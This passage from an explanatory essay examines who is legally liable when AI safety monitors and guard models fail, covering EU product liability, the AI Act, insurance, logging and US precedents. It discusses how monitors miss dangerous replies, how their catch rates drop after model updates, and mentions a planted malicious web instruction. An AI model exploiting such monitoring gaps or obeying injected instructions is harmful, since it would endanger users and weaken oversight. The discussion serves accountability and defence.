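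A second proposed EU law would have made it easier to sue over AI under national fault rules, but the European Commission withdrew it. In an interview in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Italian MEP Brando Benifei discussed the gaps this left and the case for trying again. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the centrist parties split over new rules in October.

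### Whether the country has passed its law

EU governments have until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so by late summer. Twelve others had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known public progress.

Germany has since passed its law, as the governing coalition announced in *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). The new rules cover apps and AI systems from 9 December, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026). Austria is late, and *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported on 4 December that the government still hadn't sent a bill to parliament.

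If the injured user lived in Austria and the law still hadn't passed, the case would be harder, because an individual can't normally enforce an untransposed directive directly against a private company. Austrian courts would have to interpret existing Austrian law in line with the Directive as far as that law's wording allowed, and the user might have a claim against the state for the delay.

Countries aren't supposed to adopt stricter or looser rules, but some differences remain. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude the defence for undiscoverable defects, so a monitor's builder couldn't use that defence there.

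### Who ends up paying

If several parties are liable for the same injury, the user can recover the full €40,000 from any of them. Whoever pays can then seek a share from the others. A hacker's involvement doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability, so the company would owe the same amount even if someone had planted a malicious instruction in a web page the app read. The user's own carelessness could reduce the manufacturer's liability.

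Much of the liability depends on the contract. Under Apache 2.0, the licence for gpt-oss-safeguard, contributors supply the model "as is", without warranties, and exclude liability for damages as far as the law allows. A company that redistributes the model may sell its own warranty, but it must protect the original contributors from any resulting claims. Providers of paid services usually accept some liability but cap it. Amazon's standard cloud agreement, which covers Bedrock Guardrails, has long set the cap at what the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months.

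Suppose the monitoring service costs €1,000 a month and caps its liability at twelve months' fees. If the company pays the user €40,000 and then claims against the service, it recovers at most €12,000 and bears the other €28,000. The cap doesn't bind the user, because the Directive forbids contracts that limit liability towards an injured person. A user who sued the service directly could recover the full €40,000 if the service was defective.

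A software maker with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover or assets can get more protection by having the company it supplies agree in advance not to claim against it. This suits a two-person startup that sells a monitor to a large manufacturer, but the startup remains liable to the user and would still want insurance.

### What an insurer would need to know

Insurers could charge lower premiums to companies that use monitors that work. Suppose the app would injure two people a year without a monitor, at €50,000 each, and a monitor catches 74% of the dangerous replies. The expected yearly loss falls from €100,000 to €26,000. If a model update cuts the catch rate to 37%, as happened to Shire and Kim's probe on Mistral's chat model, the expected loss rises to €63,000. An insurer that set its premium before the update would be charging far too little.

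An insurer would have to require new tests after every update and know which version of the model was running. The startup AIUC, which launched in 2025, already combines insurance with audits of AI agents against its own standard. Armilla, which offers AI liability cover backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, also assesses models. Tying the premium to a monitor's measured performance would go further than a one-off audit.

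An ordinary business insurance policy may not cover harm caused by AI. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to use standard wording from the data company Verisk to exclude harm from generative AI. The law firm Reed Smith advises companies to check whether their existing policies cover the new kinds of damage, including lost data and psychological injury.

### Missing logs

The user knows only that the app gave dangerous advice. At least four different failures could have produced the same reply.

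| What went wrong | Who is probably at fault | Record that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| The guard timed out and the app sent the reply anyway | The company | The app's request log |
| The guard read the reply and called it safe | The lab, or the company if its policy was poor | The verdict, guard version and policy text |
| The service scored the reply 4 | The service | The service's score log |
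| The service scored it 7, but the company had raised the threshold to 8 | The company | The settings on that day |

In a closed system, much of this evidence may have disappeared before anyone looks for it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that activations and the exact text in a model's context exist only briefly, and that operators rarely save them. Outside investigators also have no standard way to get evidence from a model's provider. The household app is easier to investigate because the company can keep the weights of both the model and the guard and run the same reply through the guard again. It can't do this with the monitoring service unless the service has kept its old version.

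Under the new rules, once the user has made a plausible case, a court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence and to compile new documents from its records. Courts can protect trade secrets by restricting who sees them, so a lab can't refuse just because its logs are confidential. The law firm Reed Smith warns that in many EU countries disclosure could extend to advice from a company's in-house lawyers. If a defendant fails to disclose required evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.

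The Directive's disclosure rules cover only parties that the user has sued, so a user who sues only the company may be unable to use them to get the monitoring service's scores. Suing everyone solves that problem but costs more.

A company that never kept logs has none to disclose. The recitals let a court presume a defect when a product lacks logging that the law requires, but this doesn't help the user if no law requires it. Even then, if proving the defect is excessively difficult, for example because it would mean explaining how an AI system works, the user only has to show that a defect is likely. This makes a claim against the company easier to prove, but it doesn't establish which monitor failed, so the company may be unable to recover anything from its suppliers.

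The app could keep a useful record of each reply by saving the guard's verdict, the service's score, the versions and settings in use, and a hash (a short code computed from the text). At 500 bytes per reply, records for a million replies a month would take up only 18 gigabytes over three years. The company could delete the text to protect users' privacy. If a user later produced a copy of the reply, anyone could check it against the hash.

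Three years is a sensible minimum for keeping logs, because a user has that long to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. The final deadline is normally ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 for injuries that are slow to appear. The EU's AI Act requires companies to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, but a company that deleted them then could be sued long afterward.

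### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act gives injured people no dedicated claim for damages, as Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) notes. The Act still matters in a lawsuit because breaking a mandatory safety rule can create a presumption that the product was defective, provided the rule protects against the kind of harm that occurred. Authorities began to enforce new transparency duties on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). If the app broke one of these duties by failing to tell users they were dealing with an AI, that would prove little about its advice on cleaning products.

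The Act's heavier duties apply to high-risk systems, which include AI for hiring, credit scoring and safety functions in certain regulated products. A household-advice app probably isn't one. If the company adapted its model to rank job applicants, it would need a written agreement with the monitoring service setting out the information, technical access and other help it needs to comply with the Act. An outside builder that can't explain how its monitor behaves after an update would have trouble signing such an agreement.

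The free guard could be exempt from this requirement, because suppliers of tools and components under a free and open-source licence don't need such an agreement unless they supply a general-purpose AI model. A small guard that only answers yes or no is unlikely to be general-purpose. gpt-oss-safeguard is harder to classify, because OpenAI made it from a general model and it still writes out its reasoning.

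Modifying a general-purpose model can turn a company into its provider, with duties of its own, but only for the modification. The Commission's 2025 guidelines set the threshold at roughly a third of the computing power used to train the original. Suppose the original took $10^{24}$ operations. Fine-tuning a 27-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens takes about

$$6 \times (2.7 \times 10^{10}) \times 10^{7} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{18}$$

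operations, which is about 200,000 times below the threshold. An ordinary customer who adjusts a model or a guard is in no danger of crossing it. The rules for high-risk systems are stricter, because a company can become the provider by putting its name on a system or changing what it is for.

The duties for new general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Under the original text, most duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying these until no later than December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

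### The same injury in the United States

A user injured in the US would face laws that vary by state. In a negligence claim, the user has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the injury. Running two monitors would help show reasonable care, but never having tested either of them on household chemicals would weaken the company's defence.

Product liability doesn't require carelessness in the same way, but courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let such claims go ahead in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a teenager's death after long conversations with a chatbot. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas in its messages. She also let the family pursue Google as the alleged maker of a component. The parties agreed to settle in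 January 2026, so the case produced no verdict on either point. Still, anyone whose model or monitor is part of another company's app could face a similar component claim.

The user could also argue that the monitoring service had taken on a duty to protect people. Under a rule that many state courts follow, someone who carelessly provides a safety service to one party, even for free, can be liable for physical harm to another if the first party relied on the service. The user's claim would be much stronger if the company had stopped its own safety checks because it trusted the monitor.

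The closest precedents involve fire alarms. In 1990, in *Eaves Brooks Costume Co. v. Y.B.H. Realty*, New York's highest court rejected a tenant's claim against the companies that inspected a building's sprinklers and monitored its alarm. The tenant had no contract with them and could insure its own goods more easily. That case involved damaged property, and a court might well be more generous to someone injured in a fire. Two years later, in *Sommer v. Federal Signal*, the same court considered an alarm company whose dispatcher had disregarded signals from a burning tower. It held that a contract could protect the company from liability for ordinary negligence but not for gross negligence.

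By that standard, one wrong score from an AI monitor would probably count as ordinary negligence at most, and the service's liability cap would limit what the company could recover. Leaving the monitor switched off for a week after an engineer reported the fault could be gross negligence.

Good records can also be used as evidence against a company. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025, the parents of a teenager who died by suicide allege that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content and that nobody stepped in. A company that fears such evidence might prefer a monitor that records less. That would be bad for users, which is a good reason to make logging compulsory.

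### The builder's own legal risks

Outside builders can face legal trouble even when no one is injured, because they often depend on APIs whose terms restrict what they do. OpenAI's business terms in late 2023 prohibited customers from using its models' outputs to develop competing models. Customers could train classifiers on the outputs but couldn't distribute or sell those classifiers. A company could therefore train a guard model of this kind for its own use, but a volunteer who published one would break the terms. Anthropic's commercial terms have also barred customers from reverse engineering its services or using them to train competing models without approval.

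These terms make sense against a rival that wants to copy a model, but they leave too much to the developer's judgment when applied to oversight. A change detector's hourly request is harmless, but a provider could mistake it for the start of an attempt to extract details of the model. Even without a lawsuit, the builder could lose its account, which would immediately stop a change detector or a rented judge model.

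In 2024 a group led by Shayne Longpre at MIT proposed two protections for researchers. Developers would promise not to take legal action over good-faith research that followed agreed rules for disclosing problems. They would also let an independent body help decide which researchers qualify, so that a company couldn't quietly ban its critics. The second protection matters more for tools that have to run continuously, because a researcher who wins a dispute over the terms months later can't recover the data missed in the meantime.

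The US government has given outside researchers only partial protection. Since 2022, the Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. The policy doesn't stop a company from suing researchers or closing their accounts, and testing a chatbot for bias may not count as security research. In October 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting generative AI research from a copyright rule, partly because the rule didn't cause obstacles such as account bans. The security company HackerOne published a voluntary safe harbour for AI research in January 2026, but it protects researchers only when they test the systems of companies that have adopted it.

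### Better monitors or fewer volunteers?

The case for liability is that people who sell monitors would have more reason to get them independently tested if they might have to pay for injuries. Such tests are scarce, and operators can't easily judge for themselves whether a monitor works. The objection is that a volunteer, or a lab that gives its monitor away, gains nothing when a company uses it in an app, and may stop publishing if one missed problem could lead to a lawsuit.

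The objection is mostly wrong for real volunteers in the EU, because the exemption protects them and leaves the company liable. It is stronger for a lab that can't tell whether its free guard model is exempt. Losing those guard models would be serious, since outsiders build many of their own from labs' models. The Commission could remove much of the doubt by stating in guidance that free weights in a public repository are exempt when the lab earns nothing from their use. Injured users would lose little, because a company that uses the weights commercially would still be liable.

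In the US, volunteers are less secure. Apache 2.0 protects them against the company that downloads the guard, but not against an injured user, who never agreed to the licence. The user would still have to show that the volunteer owed them a duty and acted carelessly, which would be difficult if the volunteer didn't know the app existed. The legal costs could deter volunteers more than the chance of losing.

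Liability will probably improve monitors most in consumer products, where the company that pays for injuries also chooses and tests the tools. It will improve monitors for coding agents much less, because the EU rules don't cover damage to data used professionally and the main pressure to improve these monitors comes from customers' contracts. A company buying such a monitor could ask for a higher liability cap for failures the builder says it catches, new test results after every model change, and a copy of the monitor's logs.
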